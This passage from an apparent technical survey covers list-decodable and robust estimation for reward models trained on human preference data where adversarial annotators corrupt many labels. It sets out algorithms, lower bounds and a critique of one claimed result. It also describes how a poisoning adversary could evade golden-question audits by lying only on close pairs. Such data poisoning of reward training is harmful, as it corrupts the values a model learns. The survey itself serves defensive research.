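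For this to work, the golden questions must have clear answers and look like the other questions. Liu and colleagues chose pairs on which an existing reward model was most confident, and suggest that human experts then check them. They tried the method with 90 annotators, who each labelled nine pairs, two of them golden. Half the annotators saw golden pairs that looked like ordinary questions, and the other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response.

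With the ordinary-looking questions, annotators who got both right were 92.2% accurate on the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. With the explicit instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better. Because even the annotators who failed were right about four times in five, excluding them all would discard many good labels, and counting all their labels as corrupted would underestimate α.

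The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the trial does not show how well golden questions predict accuracy on close pairs. This gap is serious because reversing the labels on the closest pairs did the most damage in Wu's experiments. An adversary who answers every obvious question correctly and lies only on close ones can get a perfect score on golden questions, whatever the value of α.

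### Guessing α too high or too low

When only a minority of the data is corrupted, a developer can largely do without knowing how much. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, start from algorithms that need an upper limit on the corrupted share. If the limit is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the answer is less accurate. They run the algorithm with a range of limits and keep the answer from the lowest one that is compatible with the answers from all the higher ones. The error is then at most about three times the bound for a known corruption level. The method needs at least one limit that is high enough to be safe and low enough for the algorithm to use, so it works only when less than half the data is corrupt.

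When more than half of the data is corrupted, the developer has to supply a minimum value for α. Suppose the true α is 0.2 but the developer sets the minimum at 0.3. The algorithm may then reject the right candidate because too few records support it. Dmitriev and colleagues can still bound the length of the list, but not the error of its best candidate. The developer can't tell from the output whether the right candidate is missing.

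Setting the minimum too low is less dangerous. If the true α is 0.3 and the developer assumes 0.1, the list must allow for about ten groups instead of three, and choosing among more candidates takes more trusted comparisons. For the mean of a Gaussian distribution, the usual bound on the error grows like √(log(1/α)), so assuming 0.1 instead of 0.3 raises the bound by only about 38%.

An algorithm by Dmitriev and colleagues avoids most of that loss in accuracy. It tries a series of values for α, from the assumed minimum, α_low, up to about one third, and records which value produced each candidate. It then drops any candidate that does not have the corresponding share of data points nearby and removes near-duplicates. The error now depends on the true α, and the length of the list is at most 1 plus a constant times (1 − α)/α_low.

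A developer whose audit found 38% agreement would therefore do better to assume a minimum of 0.1 than 0.38, although even 0.1 is a judgement about the adversary that the audit can't confirm. The guarantee is for estimating means, where each data point is a rough estimate of the answer and the algorithm can count how many lie near a candidate. A single comparison consists of a feature difference and a binary label, so it doesn't lie near any particular set of reward weights. Applying the same idea to reward models requires another way to measure how much of the data supports each candidate.

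## How an algorithm returns a short list of candidates

Estimating a mean is the simplest problem in which an algorithm can return a short list containing a good answer even when most of the data is corrupted. Each data point is a vector of d numbers, and a fraction α of the points scatter around an unknown mean, which the algorithm has to find. For reward models, each point could be a rough estimate of the reward weights based on one annotator's comparisons, and α would then be the fraction of honest annotators.

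Charikar and colleagues call a problem (m, ε) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which is within ε of the truth. Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced the idea in 2008 in work on clustering. The name comes from error-correcting codes, where a list decoder returns the few messages that could have been sent when the received message has too many errors to identify the original. The 2008 guarantees held only when a small share of the points was corrupted, and the lists grew exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the guarantees don't help with thousands of features.

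### Five groups on a line

Suppose 1,000 annotators each provide enough comparisons to roughly estimate a single number, the weight on politeness. The honest fraction is α = 0.2, so 200 of the estimates are honest. These scatter around the true weight with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the other 800 can take any value.

Almost all honest estimates lie within 0.15 of the true weight, so a window 0.3 wide and centred on the true weight contains at least 190 of them. The algorithm can therefore look for any window of that width containing at least 190 estimates, keep it, and then look for another that doesn't overlap the ones it has kept. When it finds no more, it returns the centre of each window it kept.

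The list has at most five entries, because six separate windows would need 1,140 estimates. The window around the true weight must be on the list or overlap one that is, since otherwise the algorithm would have kept it too. Two overlapping windows of this width have centres at most 0.3 apart, so at least one candidate is within 0.3 of the true weight. The list is therefore a (5, 0.3) solution in the notation above.

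An adversary with 800 estimates can create four groups that each add a wrong candidate to the list. Estimates scattered along the line, or bunched in groups of fewer than 190, add no candidates of their own. The adversary can also put estimates next to the honest ones, but the list will still contain a candidate within 0.3 of the truth.

### Why windows fail with many features

If honest points have standard deviation σ in each of d directions, a typical one lies about σ√d from the centre, or 32σ with 1,000 features. A window would have to be a ball with at least that radius, and its centre could be just as far from the truth. The average of many honest points is much more accurate, but the honest points are not labelled.

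Charikar and colleagues describe a procedure that would solve this if computing time were unlimited. It requires the honest points to have a stable mean, meaning that the average of any fraction α/2 of them is within ε of the average of them all. The procedure searches for sets of αn points with this property, and adds a set to the list only if it shares at most α²n/2 points with each set already there.

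With n = 1,000 and α = 0.2, each set has 200 points and any two sets share at most 20. Ten such sets form 45 pairs, so they would contain at least 10 × 200 − 45 × 20 = 1,100 different points, but there are only 1,000. The list therefore has fewer than ten entries, and in general it has at most 2/α.

When the search ends, the honest set must share at least 20 points with some set on the list. The average of those shared points is within ε of both sets' averages, so the two sets' averages are at most 2ε apart. However, an exhaustive search is infeasible because 1,000 points have more than 10²⁰⁰ subsets of size 200.

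### One parameter vector for every data point

Charikar and colleagues' practical alternative runs in polynomial time. Ordinary estimation fits one parameter vector w to the whole dataset, so a single extreme point can drag it a long way. Their algorithm gives each data point i its own vector w_i and solves

minimize Σ c_i f_i(w_i) + λ trace(Y), with every w_i inside the ellipse Y.

Here f_i is the loss on point i, and c_i is the weight on that point, which starts at 1. When estimating a mean, the loss is the squared distance between w_i and the point. Y describes an ellipse centred on a starting guess, and the trace of Y is the sum of the squared lengths of the ellipse's half-axes. The number λ sets the penalty for a larger ellipse.

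The algorithm penalizes the size of the ellipse, since otherwise every w_i would sit exactly on its own data point. Under this penalty, stretching the ellipse is worthwhile only in directions that reduce the loss on many points, or by a very large amount on a few. The vectors affect one another only through this shared ellipse, so an adversary can disturb the honest vectors only by changing the ellipse's shape.

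The algorithm accepts the ellipse once its trace is at most 6r²/α, where r is the greatest distance the true answer could be from the starting guess. At α = 0.2, this limit is 30r². A ball of radius r in 1,000 dimensions has a trace of 1,000r², so the accepted ellipse covers far less. It can extend as far as r in at most 30 perpendicular directions.

If the trace is larger than this, some points must be stretching the ellipse. To find them, the algorithm replaces each point's vector w_i with the best available average of the vectors of at least αn/2 points, then measures how much the loss on point i rises. The loss on an uncorrupted point rises only a little, because many other points are like it.

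Suppose the adversary puts 50 of the 1,000 points at a distant spot. The average must now include at least 100 vectors, so at least half of its weight comes from vectors elsewhere, and the loss on each of the 50 points rises sharply. The algorithm reduces each point's weight c_i in proportion to the rise in its loss, which brings the weight of the point whose loss rose most to zero, and then solves the problem again.

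This is why an adversary who stretches the ellipse a lot is easy to detect. A small group of points can do so only if moving its vectors far away greatly reduces its loss, and the loss rises by a similar amount when those vectors have to move back. Charikar and colleagues proved that, while the ellipse is too large, the honest points lose weight at no more than half the rate of the dataset as a whole, so the honest points keep at least half their weight to the end. A group of 200 points at the distant spot would pass the test, but the adversary has enough points for only four such groups.

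The last stage is clustering. After one pass, most honest points have vectors near the truth, but their distance from it depends on r, which may be large. The algorithm randomly partitions the vectors into clusters and runs again inside each one, using the cluster's smaller radius in place of r. A partition can split the honest group, so the algorithm tries many partitions and keeps the results on which at least half of them agree. Each round halves the radius. When the radius is small enough, the algorithm picks separate balls that each contain nearly αn vectors and returns their centres, much as in the example with windows.

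Clustering works for estimating a mean because the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, so each w_i is informative in every direction. The logistic loss on one comparison changes only along the feature difference x, so the clustering stage doesn't work on individual comparisons. Without that stage, Charikar and colleagues' bound for logistic loss guarantees almost nothing.

### The guarantee for means

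For means, the guarantee requires only that the honest points have bounded covariance, written Σ ≼ σ²I, which says that their variance is at most σ² in every direction. Given n ≥ d/α points, the algorithm returns O(1/α) candidates, and with high probability the best of them is within

O(σ √(log(2/α)/α))

of the true mean. The O leaves out a constant factor. With 1,000 features and α = 0.2, the theorem asks for 5,000 points, of which 1,000 are honest. Apart from the constant, the error is 3.4σ, and it stays the same however many features there are. At α = 0.05 it rises to 8.6σ.

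A list can't be much shorter than 1/α, because the data can contain ⌊1/α⌋ equally large, widely separated groups, any of which could be the honest one. If α = 0.2 and the five groups are equally likely to be honest, a list of three candidates succeeds at most 60% of the time, and a list needs at least five to always succeed.

The list is also useful when nobody is malicious. The algorithm treats any sufficiently large and compact group as possibly honest, so if two sincere groups of annotators want different things, the list contains a candidate for each. It may also contain several candidates for one group. An adversary can place a fake group beside a real one, and the algorithm then has to merge the two or risk splitting the real group.

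Charikar and colleagues did not know whether the error had to grow as fast as 1/√α. Later work proved that it does when the only assumption is bounded covariance, because an algorithm may recover only a small share of the honest points, and those may be unrepresentative. A share α of the points can lie almost σ/√α from the mean, or nearly 10σ at α = 0.01, without raising the variance above σ².

Gaussian data have fewer extreme points. The outermost 1% in any direction average about 2.7σ from the mean, and the achievable error grows only as σ√(log(1/α)).

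### Filter or split

*List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard, 2020) describes Charikar and colleagues' algorithm as requiring too much computation to be practical. The paper replaces that algorithm's large optimization problem with a method that examines the data along one direction at a time.

The multi-filter extends filtering, a standard method for data with an honest majority. A filter finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance in that direction is much greater than honest data would have, the filter removes or downweights the points farthest from the median. When honest points are the minority, the median may fall inside a corrupted group, and the filter would then throw away the honest points. The multi-filter avoids this by splitting the dataset whenever the location of the honest points is unclear. The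 steps below assume the data are scaled so that the honest variance is at most about 1.

1. Find the direction of greatest variance and project every point onto it, so that each point becomes a single number.
2. Cut off the lowest and highest α/8 of the points. The honest mean must lie inside the remaining interval or close to it, because the honest points are too numerous to fit in either tail.
3. If the points in and around the interval have a small variance (at most of order log²(2/α)), check the variance of the whole dataset. If that is small too, return the dataset's average as a candidate. Otherwise, reduce each point's weight in proportion to its squared distance from the interval and go back to step 1.
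4. If the points in and around the interval are widely spread, choose a cut t and a margin R. Make one dataset from everything above t − R and another from everything below t + R, and start again with each.

The overlap in step 4 limits the loss of honest points. Their mean lies on one side of t, and the dataset for that side contains every point within R of the mean. Chebyshev's inequality bounds how many points can lie far from their mean, so that dataset is missing at most a fraction 2/R² of the honest points.

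The algorithm also chooses t and R so that each new dataset leaves out at least a fraction 48 log₂(2/α)/R² of all the points. At α = 0.2, the fraction of honest points lost on the correct side is therefore at most 1/80 of the fraction of all points lost. Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard proved that at least one chain of filters and splits keeps three quarters of the honest weight to the end.

Repeated splitting could produce a huge number of datasets, so the algorithm accepts a split only if the squared sizes of the two new datasets add up to no more than the squared size of the old one. It may split 1,000 points into overlapping sets of 600 and 700, since 600² + 700² is less than 1,000², but not into sets of 700 and 800. It also discards any dataset with a total weight below αn/2. Together these rules allow at most 4/α² final datasets, or 100 at α = 0.2, and a clean-up step then shortens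 the list to O(1/α).

If a dataset's variance is small in every direction, its average is a good candidate because it must be close to the mean of the honest points. Suppose the honest points make up a share β of the dataset and their mean is a distance D from the dataset's average. They alone contribute at least βD² to the variance in the direction from the average to their mean. If the variance is at most V, then D is at most √(V/β). With V of order log²(1/α) and β of order α, the error is O(σ log(1/α)/√α). This is slightly worse than Charikar and colleagues' bound, by a factor of about 1.3 at α = 0.1 if the constants are ignored.

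### Faster versions

Each round of the multi-filter takes time roughly proportional to nd, the size of the dataset. In the worst case it needs about n rounds, although Diakonikolas and colleagues expect far fewer on reasonable data. Later algorithms are faster in the worst case. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) aims to match the time it takes to separate ordinary, uncorrupted clusters. The usual method for separating them finds the k directions of greatest variance, where k is the number of clusters, in time proportional to ndk. Replacing k with 1/α gives a target time proportional to nd/α.

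*Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 2020 work reached this target, and removes the remaining factor of 1/α. Its algorithm returns to splitting along single directions, but chooses them to prevent one extreme point from dominating a round, which could happen in the earlier multi-filter.

The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors in the running times.

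| Algorithm | Running time | Error of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | Polynomial in n, d and 1/α | σ√(log(2/α)/α) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) | n²d/α² | σ log(1/α)/√α |
| A descent-based algorithm from the same year | nd/α^C, with C at least 6 | σ/√α |
| *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* | nd/α | σ/√α times logarithmic factors |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues (2021) | n^(1+ε₀) d, for any fixed ε₀ > 0 | σ log(1/α)/√α |

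For 100,000 points with 1,000 features and α = 0.1, the formulas give about 10¹⁵ steps for the 2020 multi-filter, at least 10¹⁴ for the descent-based algorithm and 10⁹ for the nearly-PCA algorithm. With ε₀ = 0.1, the 2021 algorithm takes about 3 × 10⁸ steps. The formulas omit constant factors, which could cancel this last, roughly threefold gain. The gain matters more when α is tiny, as in clustering problems with thousands of groups.

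These algorithms need no more data than Charikar and colleagues' did, up to constant factors. Neither the requirement of about d/α points nor the list length of about 1/α can be improved. For estimating means with bounded covariance, there is also little room to improve accuracy, and the running time is close to the time it takes to read the data.

### Longer lists with smaller errors

Even for Gaussian data, a list whose length is polynomial in 1/α can't guarantee a candidate with an error smaller than the order of √(log(1/α)) standard deviations. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) asked in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* whether a longer list could contain a better candidate. A longer list need not require much more trusted data, because the amount needed to choose from it is roughly proportional to the logarithm of its length.

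They assume that the honest points follow a Gaussian distribution whose covariance is known and equal to I, so errors are in standard deviations. To guarantee a candidate within ε of the mean, a list of length

L = exp(O(log²(1/α)/ε²))

is enough. They also proved that some datasets require a list of this form, with a different constant in the exponent. The length doesn't depend on the number of features, but it grows very quickly as ε shrinks, because halving ε multiplies the exponent by four. If the constant were 1 and α = 0.25, an error of 1 would need about 7 candidates, an error of 0.5 about 2,200, and an error of 0.1 about 10⁸³.

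The proof first shows that a coarse list exists. A centre is plausible if a Gaussian around it, multiplied by α, fits underneath the density of the whole dataset. Suppose there were 4/α plausible centres, all at least 10√(log(1/α)) apart, and every location were assigned to its nearest centre. Each Gaussian would have at least half its mass in its own region, so each region would hold at least α/2 of the data. Together, the regions would hold at least 4/α × α/2 = 2 times the data, which is impossible. A list of 4/α centres can therefore come within 10√(log(1/α)) of every plausible centre.

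When the centres are closer together, the Gaussians overlap, and each may have only a small part of its mass in its own region. Chen and colleagues showed that the total mass of these parts still keeps growing with the number of centres. The total can't exceed 1/α, for the same reason as before, so the number of centres is limited.

The algorithm based on this proof starts with one of the coarse lists and searches around each candidate. A filter based on higher moments, such as averages of cubes and fourth powers, finds a small set of directions that contains nearly all of the remaining uncertainty. The algorithm then tries a fine grid of centres within those directions. It keeps a centre if some αn points have nearly the same moments as a Gaussian around it, unless it is too close to one already kept.

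The running time is

d^(O(log L)) + exp(exp(Õ(log L))),

where Õ also leaves out logarithmic factors. The number of data points must be at least d^(O(log L)) + exp(L). For fixed α and ε, both are polynomial in d, and Chen and colleagues give an error of 0.01 as an example of what this makes possible. But the second term in each formula is doubly exponential in log²(1/α)/ε². With the constant set to 1 and α = 0.25, even an error of 0.5 would require about e^2,200 data points. The result establishes that accurate lists of bounded length exist, but the algorithm isn't usable at the accuracies that motivate it.

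It also depends on knowing the covariance. Charikar and colleagues had earlier considered honest data drawn from a Gaussian whose covariance is unknown, except that the variance is at most σ² in every direction. In that setting, the adversary can make the whole dataset look like one round Gaussian cloud. A slightly flattened honest cloud fits inside it at many off-centre positions, whereas an equally round one would stick out at the edge. With d features and α = 0.2, even a list of 2^(d−1) candidates leaves an error of about σ/4 or more at least half the time, so no list of practical length can do better when d is 1,000.

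## Lists of candidate reward models from pooled comparisons

Many preference datasets pool comparisons without recording who supplied each one. The mean-estimation algorithms need points that scatter around the answer, and a single comparison doesn't lie near any θ. But a learner can turn each comparison into a vector whose average depends on θ, then apply the mean-estimation guarantee to those vectors.

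### Treating comparisons as points

The simplest such vector is yx, the feature difference multiplied by its label, which points towards the response the annotator chose. Suppose the feature differences are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. An honest annotator's label is independent of the components of x perpendicular to θ, so those components cancel out when yx is averaged. The component along θ doesn't cancel, because honest annotators usually choose the response with the higher reward. The average of yx over honest comparisons therefore points in the same direction as θ, which is enough to rank responses when the reward is linear.

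Unfortunately, this average is short. If z is the component of x along θ, the length of the average is the mean of yz. This can't exceed the mean of |z|, which is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and it reaches this bound only if annotators never make mistakes. For the example weights (0.8, 0.5), the length is about 0.40.

The vectors yx have variance of at most 1 in every direction, so the guarantee for means applies with σ = 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the list then contains a candidate within 1/√α of the honest average, or about 2.2 at α = 0.2. But the zero vector, which scores all responses equally, is always within 0.80 of that average, so a list containing only the zero vector would meet the guarantee without using any data. Even at α = 1/2 the bound is 1.4, and it doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

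Applying the method of Charikar and colleagues directly to the logistic loss works no better. The ellipse it produces contains some weights whose average loss on honest data is within about r/√α of the best possible, where r is the maximum length of θ. With r = 1 and α = 0.2, r/√α is again about 2.2. Setting every weight to zero gives a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69, which is already within 0.69 of the best possible because the loss can't be negative. Charikar and colleagues call their bound "essentially vacuous" in this case.

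### Why no method can guarantee a short list

A better algorithm would not solve this problem, because when half the labels follow θ and half follow −θ, every reward fits the data equally well. The adversary can create such data without knowing θ by copying every honest record and reversing its label. When α is below one half, the adversary can label its remaining records by coin flip, which adds no information.

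A list that works for every θ therefore has to cover the whole space of possible weights. Suppose θ could be anywhere in a ball of radius R, and a candidate counts as close if it is within R/2 of θ. With d features, each candidate covers at most 1/2^d of the ball. With 1,000 features, a list needs more than 10^300 candidates to have even a 50% chance of containing a close one.

This worst-case argument holds for any distribution of features, even if honest annotators never make mistakes. If the corrupted records instead follow two or three unrelated rewards, the share of labels favouring A is an average of several logistic curves, which a learner might be able to separate. But no algorithm can guarantee a short list for pooled comparisons at α ≤ 1/2 without some restriction on the adversary.

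This may be why list-decoding guarantees are hard to find for linear classifiers, which predict a label from the sign of θ·x. Most research on these classifiers assumes that only a minority of the data is corrupted, and even that case is difficult. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) cites proofs that doing even slightly better than chance is computationally intractable if an adversary may corrupt a fixed share of labels below one half and the features can have any distribution. It studies a milder model, in which each label is flipped at random with a probability that can vary from record to record but stays below one half. The heavy-contamination classifier described earlier tolerates a corrupted majority, but it guarantees nothing when the adversary's labels consistently follow a different rule. For logistic models, the closest result to list-decoding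 is the bound from Charikar and colleagues, which is vacuous.

### Numerical answers and linear regression

Algorithms can do much more when each answer is a number. In linear regression, an honest record satisfies

y = θ·x + noise,

where the noise has standard deviation σ (here a number, not the logistic function). For preference data, this would mean asking annotators how much better A is than B. Reversed answers then form a visible second line, as noted earlier, and a list of two candidates covers both.

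*List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari, 2019) begins with a method that ignores computing time. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 records with 1,000 features each, no noise and α = 0.2, so 20,000 records are honest. If the learner can divide the dataset into five groups of 20,000, each fit exactly by its own set of weights, at least one group must contain 4,000 or more honest records. On those records, the group's weights θ′ and the true weights θ give the same answers, so (θ′ − θ)·x = 0. If θ′ and θ were different, all those records' feature vectors would lie on one plane through the origin. Anti-concentration rules this out, so θ′ = θ, and the list of five sets of weights contains θ.

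An adversary can easily prevent such a division, for example with records that fit nothing. Listing every θ that fits at least one group of 20,000 records doesn't work either, because the adversary can make that list grow exponentially with the number of features. Karmalkar and colleagues instead draw groups of αn records at random from among those that a single set of weights fits. They choose the probabilities so that the draws are spread as evenly as possible over the records. Honest records then make up at least a fraction α of the records drawn, on average, since otherwise drawing the honest group more often would make the spread more even. At α = 0.2, an average draw therefore contains at least a fifth of the honest records, and about 20/α = 100 draws are enough to find the true weights with 99% probability.

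### The sum-of-squares method

Finding the right probabilities is intractable in general, so both known algorithms replace them with something easier to compute. They first write the conditions as polynomial equations. Each record has a variable w_i that marks whether the record is in the group, and the equation w_i² = w_i forces this variable to be 0 or 1. The equation w_i(y_i − θ·x_i) = 0 makes θ fit every record in the group, and the w_i must add up to αn.

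A probability distribution over the solutions determines the average of every product of these variables. The sum-of-squares method looks only for a table of such averages, for products of up to k variables, that passes certain consistency checks. For example, the average of any squared polynomial of low degree can't be negative. The algorithm can find such a table in time n^(O(k)), but the table may not match any real distribution. Any fact about real solutions that can be proved using only sums of low-degree squares also holds for the table. Karmalkar and colleagues showed that anti-concentration can be proved this way when the features are Gaussian.

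The algorithm can't sample groups from the table, so it uses the table to compute a vote for each record, which is the average θ over groups that include that record. Votes from honest records are close to the truth on average. The algorithm picks records at random, in proportion to how often they appear in groups, and returns their votes as the list. Each pick is honest with probability at least α, and an honest pick has a good vote at least half the time. At α = 0.2, each pick yields a good candidate at least 10% of the time, so a list of 44 picks has a 99% chance of containing one.

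Raghavendra and Yau (2019) independently developed a similar algorithm in *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares*. It repeatedly assumes that a particular record is honest and updates the table, until nearly all the remaining solutions have the same θ. Different choices of records lead to different candidates.

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) proved in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* that an algorithm with unlimited computing time could succeed with far less data. The table assumes Gaussian features, θ of length at most 1, a target error of 1/4 and little noise.

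| Method | Records needed | Running time | List length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karmalkar and colleagues | (d/α)^(O(1/α⁴)) | (d/α)^(O(1/α⁸)) | O(1/α) |
| Raghavendra and Yau | d^(O(1/α⁴)) | d^(O(1/α⁸)) × (1/α)^(log(1/α)) | (1/α)^(O(log(1/α))) |
| Exhaustive search (Diakonikolas and colleagues) | O(d/α³) | Impractical | O(1/α) |

With 1,000 features and α = 0.2, exhaustive search needs about 125,000 records if the constant is 1. On the same assumption, Karmalkar and colleagues' algorithm needs 5,000^625 records, or about 10^2,300. Even at α = 1/2 it needs about 10^53. These algorithms run in polynomial time only for a fixed α, because the exponent depends on α. Nobody could run them on a preference dataset.

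Noise in the honest annotators' reports also limits accuracy. Karmalkar and colleagues' error includes a term of σ/α, and Raghavendra and Yau's error is of order σ/α^(3/2). At α = 0.2, these are 5σ and 11σ. When θ has length 1, a typical reward gap is also about 1, so honest annotators would have to report gaps with an error well below 0.2 for the list to be useful. Raghavendra and Yau illustrate their result with a noise level of 10⁻⁷.

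More data can't remove this limit. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that, when there are enough features, any list whose length is polynomial in 1/α has an error of at least order

(σ/α) / √(log(1/α)).

Honest records form a band of width about σ around the line y = θ·x. If θ has length about σ/α, their y values spread over a range of about σ/α, so the band covers only a fraction α of that range. The adversary can fill in the rest so that y appears unrelated to x, whatever the direction of θ. With comparisons, y has only two possible values, so an adversary with half the records can always supply the opposite value.

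### The statistical query lower bound

Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that the gap between 125,000 records and 10^2,300 reflects a real obstacle to finding a much faster algorithm. They consider statistical query algorithms, which receive averages of bounded functions over the data, accurate to within a tolerance τ, and have no access to individual records. Estimating an average that accurately takes about 1/τ² records, so a very small tolerance requires a very large dataset.

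They proved that any algorithm of this kind that gets a candidate within 1/4 of θ must make a number of queries exponential in a power of d, return that many candidates, or use a tolerance so small that simulating it takes roughly d^(c/√α) records, where c is a constant. They summarize this as a lower bound of d^(poly(1/α)).

The proof constructs corrupted records that hide the direction of θ. Among honest records with a given answer y, the feature vectors have a Gaussian spread in every direction except along θ, where they bunch together. The adversary adds records with the same answer so that the mixture's mean, variance and higher moments along θ match those of a Gaussian, up to an order that grows like 1/√α. Averages of low-degree polynomials in the features are then the same whichever way θ points. To find a difference, the algorithm has to average higher-degree polynomials, and there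 are a great many of these in d dimensions.

The bound covers most standard methods, including those based on moments, principal directions and local search, but not every algorithm. Gaussian elimination, for example, solves equations exactly from individual records and is known to get around statistical query bounds in some noiseless problems. The bound is therefore evidence that the problem is computationally hard, but it does not prove that no fast algorithm exists. The data do contain enough information to solve the problem, since O(d/α³) records are enough for exhaustive search.

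The lower bound is also much smaller than what the known algorithms require. At α = 0.01, its exponent is of order 10, while the exponent in the algorithms' sample sizes is of order 100 million. The detailed theorem applies only when c₁/√α is at least 1, for some small constant c₁ that the paper doesn't specify. It may therefore not apply at α = 0.2, and the result doesn't rule out a practical algorithm for moderate corruption.

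Some forms of corruption are easier to handle. If the dataset consists of k equally large groups, each following its own well-separated regression, an earlier algorithm learns all k regressions in a running time that grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in k. The hard case arises only when corrupted records are designed to conceal the honest ones, and groups that simply have different preferences don't produce such records.

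### Features with only a few values

Karmalkar and colleagues proved that no algorithm can succeed without anti-concentration, however much computing time it has. Suppose each of d yes/no features, coded 1 and 0, is an independent coin flip. The true reward depends on a single feature i, so every honest answer is y = x_i. Half the records are honest, and in the other half the adversary answers 1 − x_i.

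Whatever the features are, the answer is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the data look the same whichever feature matters. A list that always contains an accurate candidate needs one for each of the d features, so with 1,000 features it needs at least 1,000 candidates, although 1/α is only 2. This example has no noise, and extra data would not help.

The same construction works for features with more values. If each feature is a rating on a five-point scale, with all ratings equally likely, an adversary who controls 80% of the records can make every answer equally common regardless of the features. In general, if each feature has q equally likely values, the adversary can do this at α = 1/q.

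The guarantee requires the share of honest records on any plane to be below α. This matters for rewards built on a checklist of features, such as whether a response cites a source or contains code, because a comparison tests a feature only if exactly one response has it. If 10% of responses cite a source, independently of each other, both or neither will cite one in 82% of pairs. All those pairs lie on the plane where the difference in that feature is zero, so α would have to be above 0.82. The developer could choose pairs that differ on each feature, but would have to do so for combinations of features as well.

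The features inside a language model take a continuous range of values, so it is unlikely that many pairs lie exactly on a plane. But when answers are noisy, pairs near a plane cause much the same difficulty. A developer would have to measure how many pairs lie near a plane before relying on any of these guarantees.

There is one exception for yes/no features, when all the weights are known to have the same size and differ only in sign. Karmalkar and colleagues' algorithm then works, with similar exponents. This condition would fit a checklist in which every item counts equally for or against a response, but few reward models are that simple.

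### A claim of near-linear cost

In *List-Decodable Regression via Expander Sketching* (November 2025), Pourali, Hashemian and Ardeshir-Larijani announced an algorithm that would remove most of these obstacles. It is supposed to need only about d/α records, or 5,000 in the running example, and to run in roughly the time it takes to read the data plus d³/α steps. The list has O(1/α) candidates.

The algorithm assigns each record to a few buckets at random, with random signs, and computes regression statistics in each bucket. It combines these statistics by taking medians of block averages, solves for θ, and removes buckets with unusually large errors. It repeats the process with about 1/α different random assignments and clusters the resulting estimates of θ into a list.

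Hiding the random assignments from the adversary doesn't explain why Pourali and colleagues avoid the statistical query lower bound, though they say it does. In that bound's hard datasets, the corrupted records come from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the algorithm, so hiding the assignments doesn't help.

The claim also conflicts with results that apply to every algorithm, including those outside the statistical query class. The claimed error bound is proportional to σ√(d/(αn)), which goes to zero as the dataset grows. With 1,000 features, α = 0.2 and five million records, it is about 0.03σ, while the lower bound proved by Diakonikolas and colleagues is about 4σ, ignoring constants in both.

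The assumptions about features are also too weak. Pourali and colleagues require features to have zero mean and to be sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in a Gaussian distribution. Yes/no features coded as +1 and −1 meet both conditions. The adversary can then answer −x_i to every question, and the list still needs at least d candidates. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) also notes that sub-Gaussian features are not sufficient for list-decodable regression.

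Since no assumption accounts for the difference, the proof probably contains an error. The argument depends on many buckets containing plenty of honest records and few corrupted ones. But the algorithm assigns records to buckets without looking at their contents, so at α = 0.2 a bucket with 10 honest records will usually have about 40 corrupted ones. The proof reaches its conclusion by applying a collision bound for sets about as large as the honest group to a set that also includes corrupted records. A later step, on medians, works only if at least four fifths of the blocks are good, but the earlier steps establish only that some constant share are.

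The experiments provide no evidence about an adversary whose answers follow a rival θ, because the corrupted answers in the synthetic tests were random numbers unrelated to the features. Such answers average out to zero, so ordinary least squares shrinks its estimate of θ towards zero but keeps roughly the right direction. Coin-flip labels have much the same effect. With 5,000 records, 20 features and α = 0.2, least squares had an average error of 3.44 in θ, and the new algorithm with a single random assignment had an error of 3.43. The full version, with ten assignments, reduced the error to 1.79.

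Pourali and colleagues designed their buckets to imitate batches. In a batch, as in *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025), the records all come from one source and are either all honest or all corrupted. A random bucket can't imitate a batch, because knowing that one of its records is honest doesn't help predict whether the others are.

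## Using the record of who gave each comparison

When a dataset records who gave each comparison, the learner can treat each annotator's comparisons as a batch, and α is then the fraction of annotators who are honest. Batches remove the obstacle that made a short list impossible for pooled data. If half the annotators follow θ and half follow −θ, every pair looks like a tie in the pooled labels, but each annotator's choices consistently lean toward θ or −θ, so the learner can separate the annotators into two groups.

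### One average per annotator

For pooled comparisons, the vectors yx (feature difference times label) had an honest average of length at most 0.80, but an error bound of about 1/√α, which swamped it. Averaging yx over the n comparisons of one annotator keeps the expected value the same and divides the covariance by n. The learner now has one point per annotator, and the guarantee for estimating means gives a list whose best candidate is within about

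1/√(αn)

of the honest average, ignoring constants and logarithms. At α = 0.2 and n = 100 that is 0.22, against a signal of up to 0.80.

An error of 0.22 turns a vector of length 0.80 by at most about 16 degrees. If feature differences are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the share of pairs that a candidate ranks differently from θ is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, which here is at most about 9%. For the example weights (0.8, 0.5), the honest average has length 0.40, so the angle can reach 34 degrees and the share 19%. When annotators make more random errors, their average is shorter, and each annotator must supply more comparisons for the same accuracy.

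A single annotator's average is still a poor estimate of the honest average. With 1,000 features and 100 comparisons, the distance between the two is typically about √(1,000/100) ≈ 3.2, four times the length of the signal. The list algorithm works by combining many annotators whose random errors point in unrelated directions.

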